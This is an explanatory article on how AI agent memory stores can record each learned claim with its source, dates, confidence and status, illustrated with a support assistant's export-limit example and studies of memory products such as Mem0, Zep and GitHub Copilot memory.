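# Storing learned claims with their source, date and confidence

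## What is lost when a learned claim is stored as a bare fact

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and its developer normally finishes training it before release. Many assistants built on such models still learn after release. They read documents, answer users, call other software, and keep some of what they learn for later use. Engineers call this memory. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, shows why it is useful with the example of a debugging assistant that has no memory, so it works out the same directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

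Some of what an assistant learns is wrong, and some becomes outdated. Du warns that one bad write can pollute a memory for many steps, because the assistant acts on what it stored and then stores the results. How hard such an error is to find and repair depends a good deal on what else the system stored with the claim.

### Where a deployed system keeps what it learns

One place to keep learned claims is an external store, a database outside the model. When a request arrives, the software around the model searches the store for entries that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model itself doesn't change. Mem0, a commercial memory layer between an application and its model, works this way. After an exchange, the application sends the conversation to Mem0, where a language model extracts short statements worth keeping. Mem0 writes these to an ordinary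 database and to a vector database, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Before the next call to the model, the application searches the store and decides which results to include. By default Mem0 keeps the extracted statement and not the transcript, so "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". This step, in which a model rewrites raw conversation or documents into short stored statements, is usually called consolidation.

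The other place is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set in training and determine what the model produces. A developer can continue the training on new material, and the model may then give the new answer with nothing added to its prompt. Knowledge learned this way is called parametric knowledge. It has no entry that anyone could open. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes it as distributed changes to the weights, which the model can draw on quickly when it runs but which people can hardly inspect, attribute or delete. Du makes the same point by asking where exactly in the weights the user's birthday is.

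The distinction was already central to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), which joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The paper named two open problems for models that rely on their weights: giving the provenance of an answer and updating what the model has learned. *Deep Research* (2025) explains that an operator updates a store through discrete operations on the data, such as adding or changing an entry. Updating weights alters the model's internal representations, and a change aimed at one statement may affect others.

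Du reports that agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve from external stores or use them inconsistently, whereas knowledge in the weights blends in more smoothly. Some researchers therefore try to combine the two. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's memory into a model's weights and found that the model did well on recent material, lost facts as they aged, and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. It proposes answering from the weights and then checking the answer against a text store. Developers can also attach add-on modules to a model whose own weights stay frozen. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists reversibility as an advantage of these modules, but detaching one to correct a single number also removes everything else in it. According to Du, most deployed agents use external stores that people can inspect.

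### The export limit

In this example, a support assistant works at a software company whose customers export their data by sending requests to its servers. The servers cap the number of requests per hour, and the assistant has come across the cap in three places.

| Date | Source | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A documentation page | 1,000 requests an hour |
| 3 March | A user | "I think the export limit is 500 an hour now" |
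| 5 March | A server response | 500 |

The assistant uses the lower figure, 500 calls an hour, to work out how far apart a customer should space the calls. It divides the 3,600 seconds in an hour by 500 and recommends one call every 7.2 seconds.

Each row of the table contains a claim: a statement that the system has taken from a source and that may be true or false. The 7.2 seconds is a claim as well, with the assistant's own arithmetic behind it. Now let a consolidation step tidy all this up, and the store may end up with a single sentence about the limit:

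> The export limit is 500 an hour.

A flat fact is a claim stored without its source, date or confidence. It may well be correct, but the missing information becomes a problem when somebody has reason to doubt it.

Nobody reading the entry can tell who supplied the figure. A system that consolidated on 3 March, when it had only a user's guess, could have written the same seven words as one that waited until the server responded two days later, even though the second system had much stronger evidence.

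The flat entry also loses the date. If a documentation page next month gives 1,000 again, the entry doesn't show which figure is newer. Users of consumer chatbots already run into this problem. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes someone who mentions training for a marathon, tears a knee ligament months later without telling the chatbot, and keeps getting meal plans for a very active person. Du describes a similar problem in software, called schema drift, in which a provider changes an interface and stored notes on how to use it become invalid. Du considers version tracking on such notes essential but says developers rarely implement it.

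The stored fact also omits the user's "I think", which marked the remark as a guess, and "now", which suggested that the limit had recently changed.

Finally, the entry doesn't record which other entries depend on it. The recommended spacing of 7.2 seconds is probably stored elsewhere as a separate bare fact. If the limit goes back to 1,000, an operator can correct the entry for the limit, but the spacing will stay at 7.2 seconds when 3.6 would be enough. An export of 10,000 requests will then take 20 hours instead of 10. No error will appear, because calls spaced too far apart still succeed.

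Keeping the old figure next to the new one does not solve this by itself. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which proposes a rival system, describes Mem0 as a store of flat extracted facts that loses their provenance when it updates them. Mem0's documentation, however, now describes an automatic step that adds a new fact without silently rewriting the old one, which preserves the history. A reader who finds only two bare sentences, one giving 1,000 and the other 500, still has to guess which to believe, or whether they conflict at all. Both could be correct if the documentation page describes the standard plan and the server response describes one customer's account.

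### What a fuller record keeps apart

A bare fact omits the claim's provenance, the system's confidence in it and the reliability of its source, which are easy to confuse. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and how the system derived it. Confidence is the probability or grade the system assigns to the claim being true. Source reliability is how likely a source is to be right, and it describes the source rather than any particular claim. The company's documentation may be very reliable in general, while a two-month-old figure from it deserves little confidence as a guide to today's limit. A user who is often wrong can be right about the current limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's first-hand observation from a claim reported by another agent that it has no reason to trust. In the example, the server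 response comes closest to first-hand observation.

A claim can go out of date while the record of where it came from stays accurate. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) draws this distinction. In its experiments, a stored belief points to the record it came from, and a newer record later withdraws the content. The pointer remains correct, since the belief did come from that record, but the belief is out of date. Likewise, "from the documentation page of 10 January" will always accurately describe where the figure of 1,000 came from, but it is not evidence that the figure still holds.

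A claim record is a claim stored with its provenance, dates, confidence and status. *Eywa* (2026), one system built on this idea, never rewrites the raw evidence. It treats the facts derived from that evidence as beliefs open to revision and links them to the material that supports them.

Commercial products have been moving in this direction, unevenly. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so deleting a chat left its memories in place. Release notes from January 2026, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, say that any past chat used in an answer will appear as a source. OpenAI's help page now extends this to saved memories, files and connected email, though it says only that sources "may" appear. When they do, users can see where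 a remembered detail came from, but not how sure anyone was of it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a memory service and describes its record format in *MemoryRecord*. Each record has content, a creation time and some identifiers, but no dedicated field for source or confidence. Developers can put either into an optional set of labels. Until June 2026, a language model had to infer the values of those labels, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026). Applications can now supply the values directly and have them pass through unchanged, which matters because a source label guessed by a model is itself a claim that needs a source.

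Research systems have much the same gap. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated seven well-known memory designs on how far each supports provenance. All seven at least partly supported recording writes and retrievals, but none fully supported handling conflicts or checking a memory against its evidence. The survey had no independent second rater, so the individual ratings are rough.

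### Tracing, reweighting and retracting

Someone investigating slow exports at the software company may need to do three things to the store, and a design can support one without the others.

Tracing means following a claim back to its sources and forward to whatever depends on it. An engineer who starts from the 7.2 seconds can trace it to the limit of 500, and then trace that limit to the server response and the user's remark. Tracing doesn't change anything in the store. Wang and colleagues point out that if the system kept no source when it wrote the claim, a later check can inspect only the claim's wording. They also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. So the engineer has to establish both which entry led the assistant to recommend 7.2 seconds and whether the evidence behind that entry justified it.

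Reweighting keeps a claim in the store but changes the confidence in it. On 3 March, the figure of 500 was supported by one hedged remark and contradicted by a published page. The server response should considerably raise confidence in it and lower confidence that 1,000 is still current. New information about a source can also prompt reweighting. If the documentation team turns out to update its pages months late, every claim taken from those pages should be rechecked, but those claims can't be listed if the store doesn't record sources. Du, writing about agents for scientific work, says that most current systems handle this kind of updating poorly or not at all.

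Retraction withdraws a claim because it was wrong or because its source failed. For example, the server response might turn out to have come from a test machine with its own limit. Only the user's remark would then support the figure of 500, and the 7.2 seconds would be in doubt for the same reason. Wang and colleagues use the term "selective invalidation" for locating the claims, actions and further memories that a bad entry has affected, instead of distrusting the whole history.

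Retracting a claim that was never true is different from replacing one that was true but has gone out of date. If the company halved the limit at the start of March, the January page was right in January, and so was any advice that the assistant based on it in February. If the page was wrong from the start, that advice was wrong too, and somebody may want to contact the customers who followed it. An operator who overwrites a bare fact makes the same edit in both cases, and afterwards nobody can tell which one it was.

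### An old idea with a new difficulty

In the 1970s, AI researchers built truth maintenance systems, programs that kept the reasons for each belief so they could drop it when those reasons failed. Database researchers developed ways to record the lineage of data, and the World Wide Web Consortium published a general model of provenance in 2013. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata let editors attach references to single statements. In current work on agent memory, *CivicBench* (2026) describes its method as close to truth maintenance, and *LEDGER* (2026) calls the ideas behind its storage well established.

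According to *LEDGER*, the difference is that the facts now come from a language model rather than a trusted application. An ordinary database stores the values a program passes to it. A model that consolidates claims paraphrases them first, and the paraphrase can sound more certain than the original. For example, Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, records a memory product turning the aside "Alice made admin last Friday" into a formal, dated statement of her promotion. *LEDGER* guards against invention by rejecting any claim whose value does not appear in the source text. That check would catch a model that wrote 5,000 for the export limit. But on 3 March it would accept "The export limit is 500 an hour", which omits the user's "I think", because the user did write 500.

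## Deciding what to record with each claim

To preserve the user's "I think", a claim record can keep the original words beside the model's rewording, along with whatever else an operator may need later. A full record for the remark of 3 March could look like this (the identifiers and the time of day are made up):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim ID | C-102 |
| Statement | The export limit is 500 requests an hour |
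| Source's words | "I think the export limit is 500 an hour now" |
| Pointer | Chat 8841, message 6, characters 1–43 |
| Channel and author | Support chat; customer U-317 |
| Valid time | From 3 March at the latest; no known end |
| Record time | Entered 3 March, 14:02; not closed |
| Derived from | The chat message; no other claims |
| Confidence | Low |
| Status | On probation |
| Extracted by | Model M-4, prompt version 7 |

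"On probation" means that the assistant may use the claim only in limited ways until it earns more support.

### What each field makes possible

The statement is the text that the search software matches and the model reads, so it has to make sense on its own. In six months, nobody would know what "It's 500 now" refers to. The extracting model may therefore supply a subject and a unit, as it did here with "requests", but it should not supply a scope. The user didn't mention which plan or which customers the limit applies to, so the statement doesn't specify them.

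A store needs to keep both the source's exact words and a pointer to the source with each claim. The exact words let a reader check the claim's wording, even if the owner of a web page changes it after the system has read it. The pointer lets the reader check the context. If a claim about exports came from a conversation, for example, the surrounding messages may show that the user was talking about a different kind of export.

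A claim often needs more than one pointer to its source. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that existing software had written from two collections of long conversations. The passages the software cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories from one collection and 51% from the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to twelve passages from earlier in the same history, they found support for about 60% of the poorly cited memories. (Language models did most of the labelling, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.) The pointer field should therefore hold a list, and an operator shouldn't assume that the model invented a memory just because the cited passages don't fully support it.

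The channel field records how the claim arrived, such as through a chat, a web page or a server response. The receiving software should fill it in, so that a chat message reading "the server returned a 500 error" isn't recorded as a server response. The author field records whose claim it is, so an operator can see that five remarks came from one customer and avoid counting them as five confirmations.

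It is easy to confuse the customer who made the remark with the model that reworded it. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance model, has terms that distinguish them. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a document or a record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. The chat message and the claim record are both entities, and the extraction run is the activity that used the message to produce the record. The agents are the customer, who is responsible for the message, and the extracting model, which is responsible for the run. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to the memory of AI agents, where they want every write to include both the source and the operation that transformed it. PROV can record where a claim came from but not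 how likely it is to be true.

The last row of the example record identifies the extraction run. If engineers discover that prompt version 7 tends to drop hedges, they can list every claim it produced and extract those claims again from the source's words. Without that field, they would have to recheck the whole store.

A derivation link is a stored pointer from a claim to the claims or evidence behind it. The record above needs only its link to the message. The recommended spacing of 7.2 seconds needs a link to the claim about the limit, so that an operator who withdraws that claim can also find the spacing.

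A hedged remark from one customer starts with low confidence. Status records what the software may do with a claim: use it normally, hold it on probation or in quarantine, or treat it as replaced or retracted. A store without a status field will probably lower the confidence of outdated claims to keep them out of answers. The January page's figure of 1,000 would then look doubtful, although it may have been correct in January.

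Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers have edited since 2012, makes a similar separation on a very large scale. An editor who enters a city's population can cite the census and add qualifiers that narrow the statement, such as the date of the count. Each statement also has one of three ranks. Editors can mark the latest figure as preferred and leave older counts at normal rank, because those were right for their dates. They mark a figure as deprecated if they know it is wrong even though some source published it, and they can add the reason. The simplest queries return the preferred statements, or the normal ones if none are preferred, so a deprecated figure stays in the database with its source but doesn't appear in ordinary answers. Since software uses ranks to choose between values, a rank is closer to the status field here than to confidence.

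### Valid time and record time

Valid time is when a claim holds in the world. Record time, which database engineers call transaction time, is when the system stored the claim and, if applicable, when it closed the entry. The system needs both to answer questions about the past after a correction, though one date usually seems to be enough.

Suppose the company announces on 20 March that it cut the limit to 500 on 1 February and forgot to update its documentation. The store closes its original entry for the documentation page and writes two new ones:

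| Limit | Valid from | Valid until | Entered | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 January | Open | 10 January | 20 March |
| 1,000 | 10 January | 1 February | 20 March | Open |
| 500 | 1 February | Open | 20 March | Open |

"Until 1 February" excludes that day, so the two periods don't overlap. *Time and Space* (2026) describes a store that uses the same convention for both clocks.

Now a customer complains about an answer from 4 March. Their exports had been failing in February, and the assistant told them the limit that month was 1,000. The support manager wants to know whether the assistant made a mistake or had bad information, so we need to query the store for what we believed on 4 March about the limit in February.

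The software selects the entries that it had made by 4 March, had not yet closed, and whose valid period includes February. Only the first row of the table meets these conditions, so the answer is 1,000. The user's remark was already in the store on 4 March, but its valid time starts on 3 March. The server response arrived on 5 March. The assistant's answer was wrong, but it followed from everything the store held about February on 4 March.

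If the store kept only valid time, it would return 500 for February and make the assistant look careless. If it kept only record time, it could show that it held both 1,000 and 500 on 4 March, but not which figure applied to February.

The store also has to close the old entry and write a new one. If it had changed "valid until" in the first row to 1 February, the query would have found nothing for February. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions TOKI, a system that uses both kinds of date to resolve contradictions and keeps the overridden facts in audit records. *Always-On Agents* describes Engram, which first saves conversations in full, later extracts facts with both kinds of date, and supports queries about what it held at a given time.

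Zep, a commercial memory service, is the best documented of these implementations. Its open-source engine, Graphiti, stores each fact as a link between two named things in a graph. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four timestamps on each link: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the link, and when the system invalidated it. Graphiti also keeps the original messages and indexes them so that the system can look up the facts extracted from a message, or the message a fact came from.

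Each message in Graphiti also has a sending time, which the extracting model uses to turn "two weeks ago" into a date. A store needs this third date whenever material arrives late. If the system reads a chat from 3 March on 6 March, "now" in the chat still means 3 March. Medical records have the same problem, and the design in *ClinicalBench* (2026) uses separate fields for the date of an event, the date of the document that reports it and the date of entry.

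When facts conflict, Graphiti always favours the newer one, even if it is less reliable. A language model compares each new fact with related facts, and if it finds a contradiction over an overlapping period, Graphiti ends the older fact's validity at the point where the newer one's begins. In the running example, the user's guess on 3 March could end the validity of the documentation page's figure two days before the server confirmed anything. To prevent that, the rule would have to consider the new claim's confidence as well as its date. Graphiti also writes the end date onto the existing link, so a second, backdated correction would presumably overwrite the end date set by the first.

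Rasmussen and colleagues, who work at Zep, report 94.8% on a test of memory retrieval, against 93.4% for the rival system MemGPT, and accuracy gains of up to 18.5% on a harder test. These figures measure the accuracy of answers. Rasmussen and colleagues leave the links between messages and facts to future work, so the results show little about how reliable Zep's provenance is. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a competing system, objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. Zep's three search methods do match only meaning, wording and position in the graph. Zep adds the dates afterwards, beside the facts it passes to the model.

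### A claim can be traceable and out of date

A source link, such as the one to the January documentation page, can't show that the information taken from it is still correct. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that can still be traced after the hotel has cancelled the booking. An assistant that checks only for a source will send the travellers to a hotel where they no longer have a room. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that every state in its store can be traced to an original observation, but adds that this holds even if the extraction was inaccurate or the summary false.

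TRACE is a software layer for teams of AI agents. It handles cases where an agent leaves a shared task and returns with old notes after the others have changed the plan. Each record includes a source receipt, a validity period, links to whatever it depends on, whether something has replaced it, and who may use it for what task. TRACE checks permission, time, relevance to the task and source separately, and the returning agent can use only records that pass all four checks.

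In the paper's travel example, the agent leaves with a booking at the Sunrise Hotel, a 9:00 train and a plan for an 8:00 pickup from the hotel. While it is away, the hotel cancels, the team books another one and the train moves to 9:30. The cancellation and the new timetable replace particular records, so software can rule out the old booking and the old departure by reading a field. The pickup plan is harder to rule out because a model has to work out that it fails, since it depended on the hotel and the train.

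In tests where updates stated outright what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage over ordinary stores. On a benchmark of implied changes, however, it scored 52.3% with one model, Qwen, against 30% for the best alternative in the main comparison. When Xiong and colleagues removed the step that looks for implied changes, the score fell by 25.8 percentage points. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the more token-efficient methods. Another method, which works out the consequences of each change when it writes to the store, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9% on a subset of the cases, but it used about four times as many tokens as TRACE.

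This is a good reason to record valid dates and replacement links, which handle announced changes with little work. Unannounced changes will need a model's judgement, but derivation links can at least narrow down which claims it has to check.

### Separating evidence, search aids and claims

A memory store also accumulates text that only helps software find things, such as keywords, nicknames and short labels. In a flat store, this text can reach the model looking just like a fact. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format called MemIR that gives each kind of text its own type. Evidence consists of verbatim passages. Cues are names, times and topics that help retrieval. Only claims count as facts, and each claim must cite at least one verbatim passage.

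In the running example, the user's sentence would be evidence, "export limit" would be a cue, and the figure of 500 an hour would be a claim. A search might match any of the three. The software follows links from matching evidence or cues to claims, and discards any match that doesn't lead to a claim. The answering model receives the claims with their evidence and dates, and has instructions to reply "insufficient evidence" if these aren't enough to answer the question.

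Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on two benchmarks, using another language model to grade the answers. The first, LoCoMo, has 1,540 questions about ten long dialogues. With GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, MemIR scored 84.6% on questions about time, against 80.7% for the next best system, and 89.5% against 87.4% on questions that need a single fact. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2%, below the 74.8% of the best other system. On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about much longer histories, MemIR averaged 48.3% and the runner-up 40.7%. It still failed most of the BEAM-100K questions about resolving contradictions, scoring 32.3% against 20.6% for the best alternative.

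These gains are useful, but neither benchmark has a category for naming the source of a fact, so they are only indirect evidence that the format helps with provenance. MemIR's prompt for writing claims is also a weakness, because it discourages sentences built around "said" or "asked" and instructs the model to write the underlying fact instead. The 3 March remark would probably become "The export limit is 500 an hour", and only someone who followed the pointer would see that a customer said it and hedged. The claims have no confidence field either. A developer who borrows MemIR's three types should add the author and the confidence to each claim.

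### How small to make a claim

A claim needs to be split into separate records if an operator could withdraw one part and keep the rest. For example, "The export limit is 500 an hour, down from 1,000, so space calls 7.2 seconds apart" needs three records because it contains a current limit, an earlier limit and a recommendation, and any of them could be wrong while another is right.

Splitting a claim too finely can lose the relation between its parts. Liu and Zhao use the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". A store that splits this into a move and a job loses the "because", which may be the part that nobody said. When Liu and Zhao had Qwen check memories as lists of isolated facts, it caught only 16.5% of the unsupported relations, compared with 60.8% when it checked each memory as a whole, although results varied a lot between models. A relation such as "because"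 should therefore be stored as its own claim, with links to the claims it connects.

The number of claims also matters. Jin and colleagues found that answers improved as they allowed more claims per page of dialogue, up to about twelve, and then got worse. They suspect that the extra claims were largely redundant.

### Whether to keep the raw text

The main argument for keeping the raw text is that memories accumulate errors as they are rewritten. Liu and Zhao checked whether the dates of events in memories changed over repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation. With the model Gemma, the share of memories with a shifted date rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round. With Qwen, it rose from 7% to 91.1%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, a system that goes back to the original message each time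 should not accumulate errors in this way.

Storage space rarely limits how much can be recorded with each claim. At a kilobyte per record, a million claims take up about a gigabyte, not counting the source documents and search indexes. Claims from the same message can share one copy of the message and the extraction details. Computation is likely to matter more, because a model has to produce many of these fields. Jin and colleagues list the extra computation among MemIR's limitations.

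Privacy is a more serious concern. "The export limit is 500 an hour" contains no personal information, but the chat it came from may include a customer's name, account details and complaints about a colleague. A company can keep raw conversations in a separate store with tighter access and a shorter retention period, and put a code in the author field instead of a name.

Recording where each claim came from can also help with privacy when someone asks for their data to be removed. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of deletion in agent memories, found that deleting the exact source record can leave behind material derived from it. When the store had a complete record of what was derived from what, and the software also deleted all the derived material, the testers could no longer recover the information. The paper treats that result as an idealised upper bound, since real stores seldom track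 every derivation.

### What to drop first

When there isn't room to record everything, the best fields to drop are those that can be rebuilt later. Search aids can be dropped first, because software can regenerate them from the statements. A stored confidence value can follow if the system keeps enough about the source and the evidence to recalculate it. A message number can replace character positions, and a code shared by a whole batch can replace the extraction details.

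Whether to record valid time is a harder decision. A model can often work it out from the source's words and the sending date, but then every question about the past needs another model call, and the answer may differ between calls. If the raw conversation must be deleted for privacy reasons, the short quotation becomes much more valuable, because it is then the only remaining record that the user said "I think".

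The source and author, the record time, the status and the derivation links are the last fields to drop, because they are easy to record when the claim is stored and very hard to reconstruct a year later.

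## Carrying source and doubt through to the answer

Storing a customer's "I think" is useful only if it affects what the assistant tells the next customer. A model may drop the doubt when it stores the claim, or a model that reads the claim later may ignore the recorded doubt and act as though the claim were certain.

Kwon, who recorded a memory product rewriting an aside about Alice's promotion as a formal statement, tested both points with an access-control task. A model receives a stored memory about Alice and a series of requests from her to use company resources. Each resource requires viewer, editor, admin or owner clearance, in ascending order. The model must grant each request, deny it or escalate it to a person. The memory describes Alice as an admin, but she is really a viewer, so any grant above viewer level is wrong. Kwon ran the task on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini,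 Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

### How doubt disappears in writing

Kwon first sent a casual message about Alice's promotion to three memory stores. Two of them, Mem0 and LangMem (a memory library from the company LangChain), use a model to rewrite conversation into facts. The third, a control, kept every message word for word. Mem0 and LangMem turned the message into a plain statement about Alice in 100% of trials, and the control did so in 0%.

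These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The main sentence of the message Kwon calls hedged was "Alice was promoted to admin last week, so her clearance is admin now", which is informal but not doubtful. Kwon also counted a claim as rewritten when the stored text no longer contained a word such as "said" or "noted" attributing it to someone. The verbatim store puts "user:" in front of each message, so its rewrite rate had to be zero. The result shows that consolidation drops the speaker, but it is weaker evidence that it drops hedges.

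A smaller test of Zep used real hedges in claims about 12 invented employees. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts and dropped the attribution from all 12 claims that had one. It also kept the original messages, so an engineer could still have found the rumours there.

Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, found the same kind of loss with a subtler cue. They compared matched statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". Three models wrote notes on 381 such pairs. In 210 pairs, the model changed "am working" to "works" and left the matching "work" statement alone. The opposite change never occurred on its own. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writing model, Mem0 made the same change to 49 of 128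 statements, Zep's engine Graphiti to 47 of 95, and another memory system, Letta, to 62 of 90.

Mem0 also tended to drop explicit time phrases. It dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104 of another 128, usually leaving only a date. The "now" in the customer's remark about the export limit is just as easy to lose. A date shows how old the remark is, but not that the customer thought the limit had recently changed.

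Repeated rewriting probably makes this worse. Liu and Zhao, who found that dates shift as a system consolidates its memories, also checked whether an event's status changed, for example from planned to completed. With Gemma, the share of memories with such a change rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round, and with Qwen from 12% to 92.6%. As with the dates, other conditions varied between rounds. In one case, a woman's hope of founding a sports academy became a statement that she was building it.

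A second model that checks each memory before it enters the store misses most unsupported memories. In Liu and Zhao's tests, three checking models accepted between 59% and 90% of them, depending on the model and the checking method.

Better instructions for the writing model can help. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a remark was recent, and wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on statements that had been confident and correct from the start. When Panthi and colleagues asked models to preserve tense, the instruction solved the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B but made it worse for two other models.

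Storing the source's words in a separate field is more dependable than relying on free-text notes. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote free-text notes on 120 temporary-sounding statements, it dropped the temporary wording from 99 of them. It preserved the user's own words in all 120 when it filled in a record with a field for them.

### How doubt disappears in reading

Kwon tested what a model responds to when it reads a memory by removing the store and putting differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the prompt. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

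| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
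| A user thinks that she is | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. The models granted everything that an admin could have and refused only what required an owner.

Naming the source had almost no effect on the decisions, but how confident the sentence sounded did change them. A claim from an unnamed user had nearly the same effect as one from an invented official system. So adding source names to confident sentences probably won't protect a store. Preserving hedges won't stop an attacker either, because the attacker can write a confident lie.

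Some hedges had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to wrong grants in 81% of cases with four of the models and 68% with Llama. Kwon read three models' explanations for granting access on this wording. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never discussed the hedge. Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 explanations that the clearance was unverified, but granted access anyway. An assistant may therefore mention a doubt in its answer and still ignore it when it acts.

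Kwon worked alone, using invented scenarios and usually a few dozen decisions per test. Kwon tested GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which were already old when the study appeared in June 2026. Kwon also tested GPT-5.4, which wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini granted 41%. The percentages describe these scenarios and don't measure how often a real product fails.

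Panthi and colleagues tested more recent models, and the results varied even more. Each model received a dated note about a user and could either use the detail to complete a task or ask the user to confirm it. GLM-5.2 went ahead without asking on 64% of the notes worded with "works" and 40% of those worded with "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap in the same direction, while Kimi K2.6 went ahead more often on "is working". GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. The researchers counted how often a model asked, not how often it made a mistake. Still, a developer who switches to a new model can't assume it will treat the same stored wording the same way.

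Blank fields can mislead a model too. Graphiti leaves a fact's end date empty while the fact still holds. When Panthi and colleagues displayed the empty date as "valid until: not set", every model they tested rated temporary-sounding facts as more likely to still be true. The record for the customer's remark has "no known end" under valid time, so the software should leave that phrase out of the prompt.

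### Labels, warnings and a second source

A remark that was true when it was made can also cause these mistakes. In another of Kwon's tests, a long chat mentioned in passing that Alice was an admin, and she later lost the role. If the same chat reported the change, Mem0 and LangMem both updated her clearance, and Sonnet made no wrong grants in 16 requests. If the change happened outside the chat, both products kept her promotion as a fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. The test used four chats and a single deciding model, so the difference between the products isn't meaningful. Mem0's entry included the approximate date of the promotion, but Sonnet still made the errors.

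One remedy is to label such memories "unverified". Without a label, all five models wrongly granted 72% of requests based on Mem0's version of the casual remark. The label reduced this to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. When the store kept the remark verbatim and labelled it, the models wrongly granted an average of 17% of requests. Without the label, only Sonnet treated the verbatim remark with any caution.

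Kwon's explanation is that models treat a label as separate from the sentence beside it, so the doubt has to be part of the claim itself. The difference in wording between a label and a doubt stated in the claim can be slight, though. In a budget-approval version of the task, GPT-4o-mini made wrong approvals in 66% of cases, with or without a note in brackets that nobody had reconciled the figure. In a related test, it made none when the claim in memory was itself that the figure had been recorded but never reconciled. Developers should probably test their exact wording on the model they plan to use.

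Kwon also tried a blunter warning, telling the models that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero for all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with correct memories, the models escalated every case, though they had decided every case correctly without the warning. A warning like this would make the support assistant send every question about the export limit to a person, including those it could have answered correctly.

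Adding a second source restored good decisions. Kwon gave three of the models a company directory with Alice's actual clearance, and all three then decided every case correctly, granting what she was entitled to and refusing the rest. They followed the directory even when the memory was stated confidently and the prompt contained no warning. Kwon made sure the directory was right, so the test doesn't cover a second source that is also out of date. But it suggests that a developer will gain more from giving the assistant something to check a memory against than from refining the memory's label.

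### Checking the source before each use

GitHub built such a check into Copilot, its coding assistant, and described the design in January 2026 in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. When Copilot learns something about a repository (a project's collection of code), it stores the claim with references to the supporting lines of code.

In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a developer's changes and notices that the same version number has to be updated in three files. It stores a record with four fields:

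| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronization |
| Fact | The version must match in the client software, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | Three files, each with a line number |
| Reason | A mismatch can break integrations or cause subtle bugs |

When Copilot starts a task, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to open the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, or the lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages Copilot to store a corrected version. If the lines still support the memory and it proves useful, Copilot stores it again with a new date. According to GitHub's documentation, *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, the system deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, and the countdown may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses it.

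This design is attractive because nobody has to keep the whole store up to date. GitHub considered a separate service to resolve conflicts and remove old entries, but judged it complex and expensive to run. Reading a few lines of code is quick, and GitHub noticed no significant delay in its tests.

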